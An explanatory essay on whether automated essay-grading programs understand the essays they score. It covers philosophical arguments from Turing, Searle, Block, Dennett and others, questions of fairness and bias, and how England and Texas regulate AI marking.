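Suppose a grader passes all of these tests. It gives the scores that competent raters would give, on both strange and ordinary essays. It marks down a letter that switches sides but not one that answers an objection, and experiments on its internal vectors confirm that it uses the writer's position. Some philosophers would say this grader understands the letters. Others would say it might understand nothing, and that no result about its scores could show otherwise.

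The debate over this question is mostly about intentionality, the property of being about something, as a reader's thoughts can be about phones. Most of the examples are machines that chat or answer questions about stories, but the arguments also apply to a program that grades essays.

### An oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He asked instead whether a computer could do well in the imitation game, the written guessing game that Page later adapted for his five judges. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

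The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. We couldn't be sure that other people think either, yet we politely assume that they do. He added that examiners already use questions and follow-ups to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, a poet explains that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

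A grader could take the same kind of exam. The examiner could start with the letter that begins by calling for a ban on phones and ends by allowing them, and ask why it got a 2. The examiner could then ask whether the score would change if the claim about safety began with "some believe", and then whether it would matter if the writer never answered those people. Each question can depend on the last answer, so a grader that only had prepared comments couldn't answer many of them.

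Neither Page's program nor an encoder model could take this exam, because both produce only a number. This doesn't prove that they understand nothing. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail his game. He also thought consciousness was mysterious, but that we didn't need to solve the mystery to answer his question. A good exam result therefore wouldn't satisfy critics who want a reader that an essay can move.

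### Grading in a language you can't read

The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a program can give good answers without understanding. His main example was a group of programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. The programs could answer that he didn't eat it, though that isn't in the story.

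Searle objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands a story, but not to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind. To show what was wrong with strong AI, he imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following rules.

Searle's Chinese Room can be adapted to essay grading. A woman who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass her a rubric, some scored essays and a new essay, all in Chinese. A rulebook in English tells her how to match the symbols by shape and which ones to pass back. The symbols she passes back mean that the essay gets a 4 and that its second reason needs more support. The rulebook is so good that nobody outside can tell her reports from those of a Chinese teacher. But she doesn't know what her reports say, that the essay is about phones, or even that it is an essay.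 A computer that follows the same rules has nothing that she lacks, so Searle would conclude that it doesn't understand the essay either.

The simplest grading programs don't need to understand an essay to score it. Someone who can't read English could do the same job by using the spaces to count the words, then looking up a score for that count. On the ASAP 2.0 essays, those scores would match human scores almost as well as a second person's do.

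Nobody could do a language model's work by hand. A small model with 8 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a 400-word essay, which has about 530 tokens, takes over four trillion multiplications. At one every ten seconds, a person would need more than a million years. Searle's Chinese room argument depends not on speed but on our intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese. We get that intuition by picturing someone leafing through a rulebook, which is very unlike what a language model does.

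The argument behind the story has two premises: certain brain processes cause intentionality, and running a program is never enough by itself to produce it. If both are true, the brain doesn't produce intentionality just by running a program, and any machine that has intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. The room is meant to support the second premise. Programs manipulate symbols by their form and, in Searle's terms, have syntax but no semantics.

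Searle's wider target is functionalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. On this view, a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role.

### Replies to the Chinese Room

The systems reply is that the woman is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored essays. The whole system may understand Chinese even if she doesn't. Searle answered that she could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in her head. The whole system would then be inside her, and she still wouldn't understand the essay. Some defenders would say she now contains two systems, one for each language. Searle replied that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

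This answer concludes too quickly that nothing inside the woman understands because she doesn't. If she memorized a chess program as strings of ones and zeros, she could beat a grandmaster without knowing that she was playing chess. Something in her would be playing chess well, and she couldn't detect it by asking herself what the digits meant. Searle is right that this doesn't prove that the system understands anything, but her ignorance doesn't rule it out.

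In the robot reply, the program runs in a robot with a camera and arms, so it can find phones and pick them up. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He also thought the camera wouldn't help, because its signals would reach the woman as more symbols, and she wouldn't know that any of them came from a phone.

Others object that we judge whether people understand by their behavior, so we should judge computers the same way. Page made a similar point when he asked how we know that a human judge is qualified. Searle replied that he was asking what we mean when we say someone understands, not how we know it. He agreed that it would be rational to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person. But he would withdraw the attribution if he learned that a program explained the robot's behavior, because he thought a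 program alone can't supply the causal powers of a brain. He didn't identify those powers, so we can't check a machine for them.

Searle also argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, so there is no reason to think a simulation of understanding would understand anything. Grading may be more like arithmetic, though, because a machine that simulates addition gives a real sum. Searle said that his adding machine could calculate, though it had no intentionality. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still hold that the program really grades essays. To use the Chinese Room to support the comprehension objection, a critic also has to show that grading, unlike adding, requires intentionality.

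### A list of every possible essay

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), also denied that the right behavior is enough for intelligence, but for a different reason. He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one person always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

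The equivalent for essays is a machine with a list of every possible essay and the score that a panel of excellent teachers gave it. This machine would pass every test based on controlled edits, because the edited essays are on the list too. But it would only be matching strings of letters. If scoring every possible essay correctly proved understanding, this machine would understand essays.

Block considered the objection that such a list is too long to exist. He supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words. On that figure, the number of 400-word essays made of twenty such sentences would be

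$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{20} = 10^{300},$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

The size of the list matters more when we ask how real grading models work. Even a model with a trillion weights has only $10^{12}$ numbers to store what it has learned. If it accurately scores essays it has never processed, it can't be looking up the scores, so it must be using features those essays share with earlier ones. Block allowed for this, writing that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

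But a grader can also generalize without understanding. Page's formula worked on new essays even though nothing in it stood for a claim. Block thought intelligence requires a certain "richness" in the processing, but said he couldn't specify what that was. His argument is a good reason to look inside a grader, but we can't learn from it what we'd have to find there.

Real grading programs can also work partly like the list. The prize competition's essays and scores have been public for years, and a language model trained on them might recall a score rather than work it out. Programs do tend to agree with human raters more on public collections than on classroom work, though there are many other possible reasons for that. Testing on new essays would remove the problem.

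### Treating the grader as a reader

At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially, with each further sentence multiplying the work. This definition would rule out the list. Block replied that Dennett was no longer judging by behavior alone, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the program.

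Block also described a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It might avoid the combinatorial explosion, but he doubted that it would be thinking. A grader of this kind would simulate a teacher's whole body and report the score the simulated teacher typed. Many functionalists would say that the simulated teacher understood the essay, and Block admitted that his case against such machines was incomplete.

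Dennett is better known for the intentional stance, which he introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Taking this stance means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He pointed out that we could predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its design, but that it's usually easier to assume it wants to win and will choose a good move. In later work, he argued that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of a system's behavior, the system really does have beliefs, and there is no further inner fact to discover.

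On Dennett's view, controlled edits are direct evidence about understanding. If we treated Page's program as a reader who wants well-argued letters, we'd wrongly expect it to mark down a letter with shuffled sentences, while his formula would predict the score exactly. No formula that a person could use predicts the scores of a large language model. If we could predict them across reversals, concessions and unfamiliar topics by assuming that the model follows the argument and applies the rubric, Dennett's view implies that it understands the essays to that extent. If we could predict them better by assuming that the model rewards long essays with few mistakes, it wouldn't count as understanding them.

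Searle thought that we speak only metaphorically when we describe machines as perceiving or understanding. We say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, he wrote, because we extend our own purposes to our tools. On Dennett's view, understanding comes in degrees, and a grading program could have some. Searle accepted that understanding can be partial, as his own was of German, but insisted that a computer has none.

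### Words and what they stand for

Language models prompted a new version of the dispute. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, the marks or sounds themselves, can't learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to communicate.

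Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages and learns to use words as they do. It has never been on land, so its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick out a coconut. The two people could instead be teachers who send each other students' letters about phones and discuss the scores. The octopus might learn to write convincing comments and predict the next score. But if a phone sank to the seabed, the octopus wouldn't know that this was the kind of thing the letters were about.

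Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the example assumes that reference, the link between a word and a thing, determines meaning. Some meaningful terms, such as "justice", have no obvious object to point to, and others, such as "perpetual motion machine", describe something that can't exist. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we've seen. We can imagine stamps that are microscopic, bigger than a house or entirely online, and we'd recognize them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters so that the letters get delivered.

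On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of a concept comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Text could reveal those relations because people with the concepts wrote it, much as measurements of the moon's movement can support a theory of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered key parts of how colors relate to one another without having seen any. They don't claim that language models have fully human concepts, and they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They argue that we can't determine what a model means by a word from its training data and architecture, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

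This reply is especially strong for essay grading, because "thesis", "counterargument" and "concession" name relations between claims, not things a camera could find. Without ever encountering a phone, the octopus could learn that letting phones into schools conflicts with banning them, and that "some believe" attributes a view to other people. It would have less basis for judging whether a frightened child could reach her parents within thirty seconds, though texts contain a good deal of information about that too.

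The argument about form has also become harder to apply. Many current models learn from pictures as well as text, so they don't fit its premise. Encoder models learn from essays and human scores. The people who gave those scores know what phones are, but a score of 4 out of 6 doesn't connect the word "phone" to anything.

Philosophers haven't settled the matter since. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other replies to the skeptics. In 2024, Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a speaker can refer to things without having had contact with them. Most of us can talk about the Andromeda galaxy only because we belong to a community that has long used the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in much the same way. In 2023, Pavlick argued that the question is empirical, so researchers should study models' representations, as they do with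 probes, instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

The skeptical view still has defenders, as the title of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) shows. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws on an argument by Sambrotta (2025) that language models follow statistical patterns rather than norms of inference. A student who argues that schools should ban phones is committed to rejecting the claim that schools should allow them. If she then makes that claim without explanation, she has made a mistake, not just written something unusual. Grading consists of judgments like this. A skeptic could say that a model has only learned that low scores tend to follow such passages. It isn't clear what experiment could distinguish learning that pattern from recognizing the mistake, since a model that had learned the pattern well enough would also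 call the passage a mistake and explain why.

### A test of argument that didn't require one

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The survey took place before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so the balance may have shifted.

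One test of language models is very close to essay grading. It gives a short argument, such as that felons should be able to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The model must choose which of two statements fits the argument, that stealing a car is a felony or that it isn't. BERT, the encoder model behind many essay graders, did almost as well as people. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's results fell to about the level of guessing.

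Mitchell and Krakauer conclude that a test that measures understanding in people may not measure it in a language model, which can learn correlations that no person would notice. The example also shows that much of the dispute about a particular system can depend on ordinary facts, since researchers didn't need a theory of intentionality to find out that BERT wasn't following these arguments.

Mitchell and Krakauer then ask what we should say if such correlations eventually do everything that human understanding does. Calling them shortcuts might no longer make sense. They suggest that there may be several modes of understanding, suited to different problems. A grading model might keep track of who holds which view in 10,000 letters about phones, which no person could do, without understanding what it's like to be bored in a lesson. We'd learn more by finding out which of a reader's abilities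 the model has than by asking whether it "really" understands.

### What a reader brings to an essay

In his chapter *Can't Touch This* (2006), the writing researcher Chris Anson uses Schank's programs to make nearly the opposite point to Searle's. Searle assumed that the programs answered perfectly and denied that they understood. Anson looked at their mistakes, which showed how much a human reader adds to a text. If we read that John wants to marry his friend's wife and has bought some arsenic, we infer a murder plot at once. A program of that time needed someone to supply every step, from getting rid of the friend to finding out where to buy poison.

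Anson also tried Summary Street, a program that scored students' summaries with the same kind of word statistics that McGee had tested. The original passage described Aztec human sacrifice. In Anson's summary, the altar was in a cave instead of on top of a pyramid, and the victims were priests instead of captives. The program gave him a high score and praised him for including so much extra information.

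He concluded that computers couldn't read as people do and wouldn't for generations. His prediction has proved wrong about inference, since today's language models easily infer the unstated connection between the marriage and the arsenic.

The rest of his argument doesn't depend on what programs can infer. Anson thinks writing loses its point when the reader doesn't share a situation and a purpose with the writer. A student who writes a letter about school phones wants to change someone's mind, and a grading program has no opinion to change. Anson also quotes Schank's remark that his programs could read a story a hundred times without getting bored, because reading didn't change them. The same is true of a language model whose weights stay fixed while it grades. That may make an exam fairer, since the grader doesn't change between the first student and the last.

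Human raters don't fully meet this standard either. In an exam, they read the letter to score it, not as the newspaper readers it is meant to persuade. Anson accepts that such tests already have little real purpose, so his objection is stronger against programs that replace a teacher in a class than against those that replace a second rater in an exam.

In recent philosophy, *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly treats whether language models understand as secondary to where meaning arises when a person uses one. If a student reads a model's comment, sees what was wrong with her second paragraph and fixes it, the exchange was meaningful to her whatever happened inside the model. The paper also cites O'Connor's conclusion that behavior alone can't settle whether a language model is a fellow participant in our "language games", Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities that give words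 their use.

### Three graders

The table applies each position to a feature counter such as Page's program, an encoder model such as DeBERTa, and a prompted language model such as GPT. The last column shows what could change the verdict.

| Position | Feature counter | Encoder model | Prompted language model | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by performance | Can't take the exam | Can't take the exam | Yes, if it does well under long questioning | Its answers |
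| A program is never enough | No | No | No | Only the discovery of brain-like causal powers in the machine |
| The processing matters | No, it's too simple | Depends on the processing | Depends on the processing | Evidence from inside the model |
| Intentional stance | No, the formula predicts better | Only if "it follows the argument" predicts its scores best | Only if "it follows the argument" predicts its scores best | Its scores on varied essays |
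| Form isn't meaning | No | No | No, if it learned only from text | What it learned from |
| Meaning is conceptual role | No | Partly, if its internal states are related as our concepts are | Probably in part | Evidence from inside the model |
| Reading needs a shared purpose | No | No | No | Nothing about its scores |

Nobody on this list thinks that the feature counter understands essays. Its public formula is enough to show that it doesn't, because no part of the formula represents a claim an essay makes.

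Three of the positions leave room for an encoder model to understand an essay, but the DeBERTa graders hardly responded when essays were reordered, and one of them rewarded repetition. Their scores are easier to predict by assuming that they respond to good sentences and length than by assuming that they follow an argument. These graders may have picked up some of what individual words and sentences mean, but there is little sign that they followed the essays.

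The positions differ most sharply over prompted language models, and the disagreement is partly about facts that researchers could collect. Turing would want to question the model at length. Block would want to know how it arrives at a score. Piantadosi and Hill would want to know how its internal states for "concession" and "counterargument" are related. Applying Dennett's view would require testing the model on essays that reverse their position, on many topics and in both directions. Bender and Koller's argument depends on whether the model learned from anything besides text.

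If a model regularly missed the reversals, even when asked about them directly, people on every side could agree that it hadn't followed those letters. Catching the reversals would persuade only those who judge by performance or prediction, though evidence that the model used the writer's position in its scores might also persuade those who care about how it processes the text. Searle would still say that the program only manipulates symbols, and Anson would say that nobody had read the letter.

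## Must a grader understand an essay to grade it fairly?

Whether a program understands essays is a separate question from what it needs to grade them fairly. Few people would call the marks from a multiple-choice scanner unfair, even though the scanner understands nothing. An examiner who understands every line of an essay can still grade it unfairly by marking it down because she dislikes the student's views on religion.

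Essays and multiple-choice questions require judgment at different stages. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, Williamson (2026) points out that the judgment behind a multiple-choice test goes into writing the question and the answer key. Any person or system that can tell which option the student chose can then mark it. With an extended essay, much of the judgment has to happen during marking.

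### A perfect grader

In *MARC*, the education researcher Victoria Elliott argued that many complaints about automated grading are technical and that better technology will eventually resolve them. She imagined MARC, a technically perfect grader, to find out which objections would remain.

MARC learns each task from 100 essays that a senior examiner has marked, covering the full range of quality. It finds the features that best predict her marks, including proxies for deep argument and careful construction. Students can't game it, and it checks facts often enough that they will find it easier to learn facts than to invent them. It also estimates how likely each mark is to be right and sends essays with doubtful marks to a person.

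MARC always gives the same essay the same mark. A human examiner might mark it differently after a bad day at school, after drinking to get through a pile of scripts, or after taking offense at the student's religious views. And because there is only one MARC, no student's mark depends on which examiner they get.

Elliott then argued that MARC's marks would be valid too. In her view, an essay has no single right mark, and examiners in England predict the mark that the Principal Examiner, who sets the standard, would give. MARC predicts the same mark by other means, so Elliott concluded, "If her awards are valid, MARC's must also be."

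This takes Page's case for proxies to its limit and is hard to fault for essays where MARC and the examiner would agree. A student who deserved 15 marks and got 15 hasn't lost any because of how MARC arrived at them. But a real program also has to match the examiner on essays she never marked, and her own marks have to be right.

### Essays unlike the first hundred

Suppose one student in 200 switches sides halfway through a letter without acknowledging it. The chance that 100 randomly chosen letters include no such reversal is 0.995^100, or about 61%. Choosing letters that cover the full range of marks might not help, because there are many ways to earn a low mark.

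As a safeguard in such cases, Elliott has MARC refer doubtful essays to a person. A real program can do this only if it can detect when its score is likely to be wrong. An essay in another language is easy to flag, but a letter that switches sides can have ordinary vocabulary, length and grammar. A grader that relies on those features could give it the wrong score with high confidence. Williamson reports that language models' stated confidence doesn't always match their accuracy. She also cites Lottridge and colleagues, who found that shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language fooled BERT graders more easily than they fooled an older feature-based program.

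Human examiners may use proxies too. Elliott notes that researchers know too little about examiners' thinking to rule this out. In her research, examiners accepted a plausible statement unless they knew something that directly contradicted it.

Williamson argues that human markers, whatever shortcuts they take, can always fall back on understanding what they read. She cites research by Suto and Greatorex, according to which examiners may simply match a strong answer against the mark scheme but tend to scrutinize one that is long or unexpected.

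A grader may not need to understand most essays to grade them fairly, but some student will write an essay on which the proxies fail, and understanding guards against misgrading it. This is an argument about accuracy, so it would no longer count against a program if testers could show that the program handled unusual essays as well as examiners do.

A grader can also be unfair while giving mostly accurate marks. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the evidence a student is allowed to submit. Williamson points out that, without further investigation, nobody could tell whether an AI system had based its score on only the first half of an answer. Such a system might be accurate on average, because students who begin well usually continue well, but it would be unfair to a student who saved her best argument for the end.

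### When the examiner is wrong

A program trained on many marks can be more accurate than the people who gave them, as Page's was, because random errors tend to cancel out, but it will still learn their biases. If an examiner gives a 3 to every informally phrased essay that deserves a 4, the program will learn to do that too. Its scores for those essays will agree perfectly with hers, and it will repeat her mistake for every student who writes one.

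Williamson cites Paul Newton, an assessment researcher, who observes that the public tolerates random marking errors more than bias. Newton attributes this to why societies adopted exams, which was to replace bribery and nepotism as ways of distributing opportunities. A mark that depends on who the student is undermines that purpose in a way that a random error doesn't.

A program's bias is easier to look for than an examiner's, because testers can give the program thousands of pairs of essays that differ only in phrasing. But scoring without examiners' marks to learn from doesn't guarantee fairness. In a study Williamson describes, Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o score essays without giving it any scored examples. They still found differences between racial and ethnic groups, and couldn't determine which aspects of the essays caused them.

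Even good marks go out of date as teachers and examiners gradually change what they value in a subject. A program trained on one year's marks would keep applying that year's standard.

According to Williamson, the testing researchers Bennett and Zhang accept something close to Elliott's claim. They would treat human and program marks as interchangeable if the human marks had complete evidence of validity and the program agreed with them almost perfectly, but they consider these conditions very unlikely to be met. MARC would inherit the examiner's validity, as Elliott says, but also her systematic faults.

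### Does an essay deserve a reader?

In April 2013, the executive committee of the US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) approved a position statement against machine scoring. NCTE argued that computers can't recognize logic, humor or the quality of evidence, and that they score less accurately as essays get longer. It warned that testers would respond by setting shorter tasks, and that teachers would have to neglect what matters most in writing. It also argued that scoring surface errors disproportionately penalizes nonnative speakers. It recommended instead that teams of teachers assess portfolios of each student's work.

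Some of these claims describe the programs of 2013 better than today's language models, and MARC would overcome most of them. But NCTE also raised an objection that would apply even if every score were correct. It argued that writing exists to create human interactions, and that machine scoring takes this purpose away. Students, it said, would conclude that writing "is not worth their time" because the people who teach and assess them don't think it is worth reading.

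Elliott replied that not all writing needs a reader, since people keep diaries and write to sort out their own ideas. Like Anson, she thought exam essays rarely have a real audience. She also thought examiners are most likely skimming, with their attention divided between the essay and the mark scheme. A critic could answer that this is a reason to give examiners more time.

She wrote that children deserve to have their schoolwork read and answered, but that students write exams to earn a certificate and deserve a fair grade in return.

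Elliott thought that parents, teachers and students would prefer a quick and accurate grade to a careful reading if they had to choose. The little evidence available doesn't support her guess. She cites a 2013 *Guardian* online poll in which 87% of 295 respondents opposed teachers using software to grade students' work. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use AI in marking. But neither source describes a choice between a human reader and a more accurate mark, and some people may have objected because they expected the marks to be worse.

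Elliott found her own argument logically convincing but still disliked the idea, and she traced her unease to emotion. Candidates for the GCSE, the exam English students take at 16, can get high marks by making the examiner laugh or cry, and a computer can't laugh or cry. But she pointed out that examiners shouldn't mark by their own feelings. They can recognize that a piece would move other readers even if it doesn't move them, on their thirtieth essay of the day. She thought MARC could detect many of the same features, though perhaps not whether they were used skillfully or clumsily. She added that her suspicion might come partly from having earned extra money as an examiner.

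Her compromise, taken from the researcher Paul Deane, was to use programs as second markers, so every essay would still have a human reader.

### Writing for the grader

In Texas, a program scores most of the state's test essays, and one teacher there told the *Austin Chronicle* that she makes sure her students know this. She thought she had used AI to score one of their practice essays. Her reason was that "this is who's going to be your evaluator".

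Elliott defined MARC as a program that students can't game. She expected real programs to become so hard to fool that students would find it easier to learn to write a good essay, and joked that a student who still fooled one would deserve an A for ingenuity.

Until then, students who learn which proxies raise their scores can aim for those instead of quality, and the agreement that testers measured beforehand may no longer hold. Williamson cites researchers who warn that, for this reason, trials can misrepresent a program's accuracy if the students don't expect a program to mark their work.

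Students also tailor their essays to human examiners. Elliott notes that GCSE candidates commonly make up statistics for persuasive essays. But students can fool an examiner who follows the argument only by writing something that resembles one, whereas padding can fool a grader that rewards length. A grader's ability to follow an argument therefore affects what students practice, even if its marks agree with an examiner's at first.

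### A reason for the mark

Nobody could say exactly how MARC reached a mark. Elliott saw some advantage in this, because an opaque system is harder to game. But Ian Bauckham, who heads the regulator, argues in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that even a "technically perfect" marking system fails if people don't understand how it works or who is responsible when it goes wrong.

Some philosophers call this a double standard, since people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Williamson describes Jocelyn Maclure's reply that we shouldn't compare a program with one person's mind. Courts have procedures to limit the effects of a judge's biases, and exam boards likewise train examiners and monitor their marks. This is a good argument against leaving a program unsupervised, but an exam board could also apply similar checks to a program.

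A student who appeals against a 3 needs someone to show her, from the essay and the mark scheme, why it deserves a 3, or else to change the mark. She doesn't need to know what the examiner was thinking. A person could review the mark in this way whether an examiner or MARC had marked the essay first. The objection therefore supports a right to review by someone who can follow the essay and answer for the decision, but it doesn't show that the first marker must be human.

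### The rule in England

In September 2023, Ofqual told all awarding organizations, the bodies that run qualifications, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules (Ofqual, 2024). It said that marking decisions must involve human judgment, and that the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency call for caution. AI may still help to check human marking.

The ban on AI as the sole marker follows partly from Ofqual's description of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". MARC would fail this requirement however good its marks were, because it is not a person.

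Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026. Its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

Comprehension is part of Ofqual's reasoning, but it can't be the whole basis of the rule. In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), two staff members write that current systems lack "true semantic understanding" and that students expect trained examiners who understand the subject. But in the 2024 paper, Ofqual distinguishes AI from computer-based marking that follows fixed criteria set by human experts. Such a program understands no more than a language model does, but people made the judgments in advance and can explain them. The rule therefore seems to rest mainly on human judgment and accountability, with doubts about accuracy as a further reason for caution.

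The e-Assessment Association, an industry body, argued for the accuracy of AI marking in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. It noted that human markers get tired and drift from the standard. It also described a project, similar to MARC, in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on over 91% of tens of thousands of responses and referred those it was less certain about to people. We would need to know how large the disagreements were, and which students they affected, to judge whether the marks were fair.

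### The rule in Texas

In Texas, a program is the first to mark essays on the state's school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure. Essays earn up to three points for the development and organization of ideas and up to two for language conventions.

1. The agency trains the program on human-scored answers to each question.
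2. It tests the program on answers kept out of the training. The program must agree with people as often as people agree with each other, and its scores must have a similar distribution.
3. The program scores every answer in English. People score all the answers in Spanish.
4. At least 25% of the answers also go to people, including any that the program marks as unusual or scores with low confidence. The human score is then final.
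5. A school district can ask for a person to rescore an answer. There is a fee, which the agency waives if the score changes.

The main requirement is accuracy, measured as agreement with people. The human checks and rescores add some accountability, but nothing in the procedure requires the program to understand an essay. Human scorers must show "a complete understanding of the rubrics", but they show this by scoring a qualifying set correctly, which also tests agreement.

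The program flags answers that are very short, mostly duplicated or full of unfamiliar vocabulary. These flags should catch repeated paragraphs and perhaps BABEL's essays. The listed flags would not catch a fluent essay that switches sides unless it also got a low confidence value.

The state had practical reasons for the change. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that a redesigned test had six to seven times as many written answers, but the state would need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers instead of about 6,000. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

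Critics doubt that the scores are equivalent. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, noted that about 80% of written answers on one English exam got zero in a fall round, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when only people did the scoring. The agency replied that many fall candidates were retaking the test after failing to meet the standard. The two groups differ too much for the comparison to show whether the program scored more harshly than people.

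The *News-Journal* also reports that about a third of the scores went up when Dallas had thousands of tests rescored. This shows that a review can matter a great deal to the students who get one. It doesn't give the program's error rate, because a district can choose which tests to send, and a second human scorer would also change some of the first one's scores.

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). These students no longer need their district to request a rescore. The announcement doesn't specify whether people or the scoring program do the rescoring.

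| | England | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | One reason for requiring human markers | Not required of the program |
| Accuracy | Concern about errors and bias supports the ban | The program must match human agreement |
| Accountability | People must exercise judgment in marking | People check a share of answers and rescore on request |
| Could MARC be the only marker of an essay? | No | Yes, for most essays in English |

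### Practice and final exams

A wrong mark on a final exam can lose a student a university place. Practice essays carry much less risk, because the student can ignore a wrong mark, ask the teacher or try again. Williamson expects AI marking to become more acceptable in low-stakes work first, and Elliott suggests that instant scores could let teachers set many more practice essays.

But practice may require more understanding than an exam does. Useful feedback has to identify what is wrong with an essay, which a program can fail to do even when its mark is right. Some developers warn students about this. Williamson quotes the warning on AcaWriter, a classroom tool, that it "does not really understand your writing the way people do".

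Teachers also learn about their students by reading their work, as both Elliott and Bauckham note. A teacher could use a program to score extra drafts and still read some of the essays. If she has the program score every essay, she may get accurate scores without learning how her students think.
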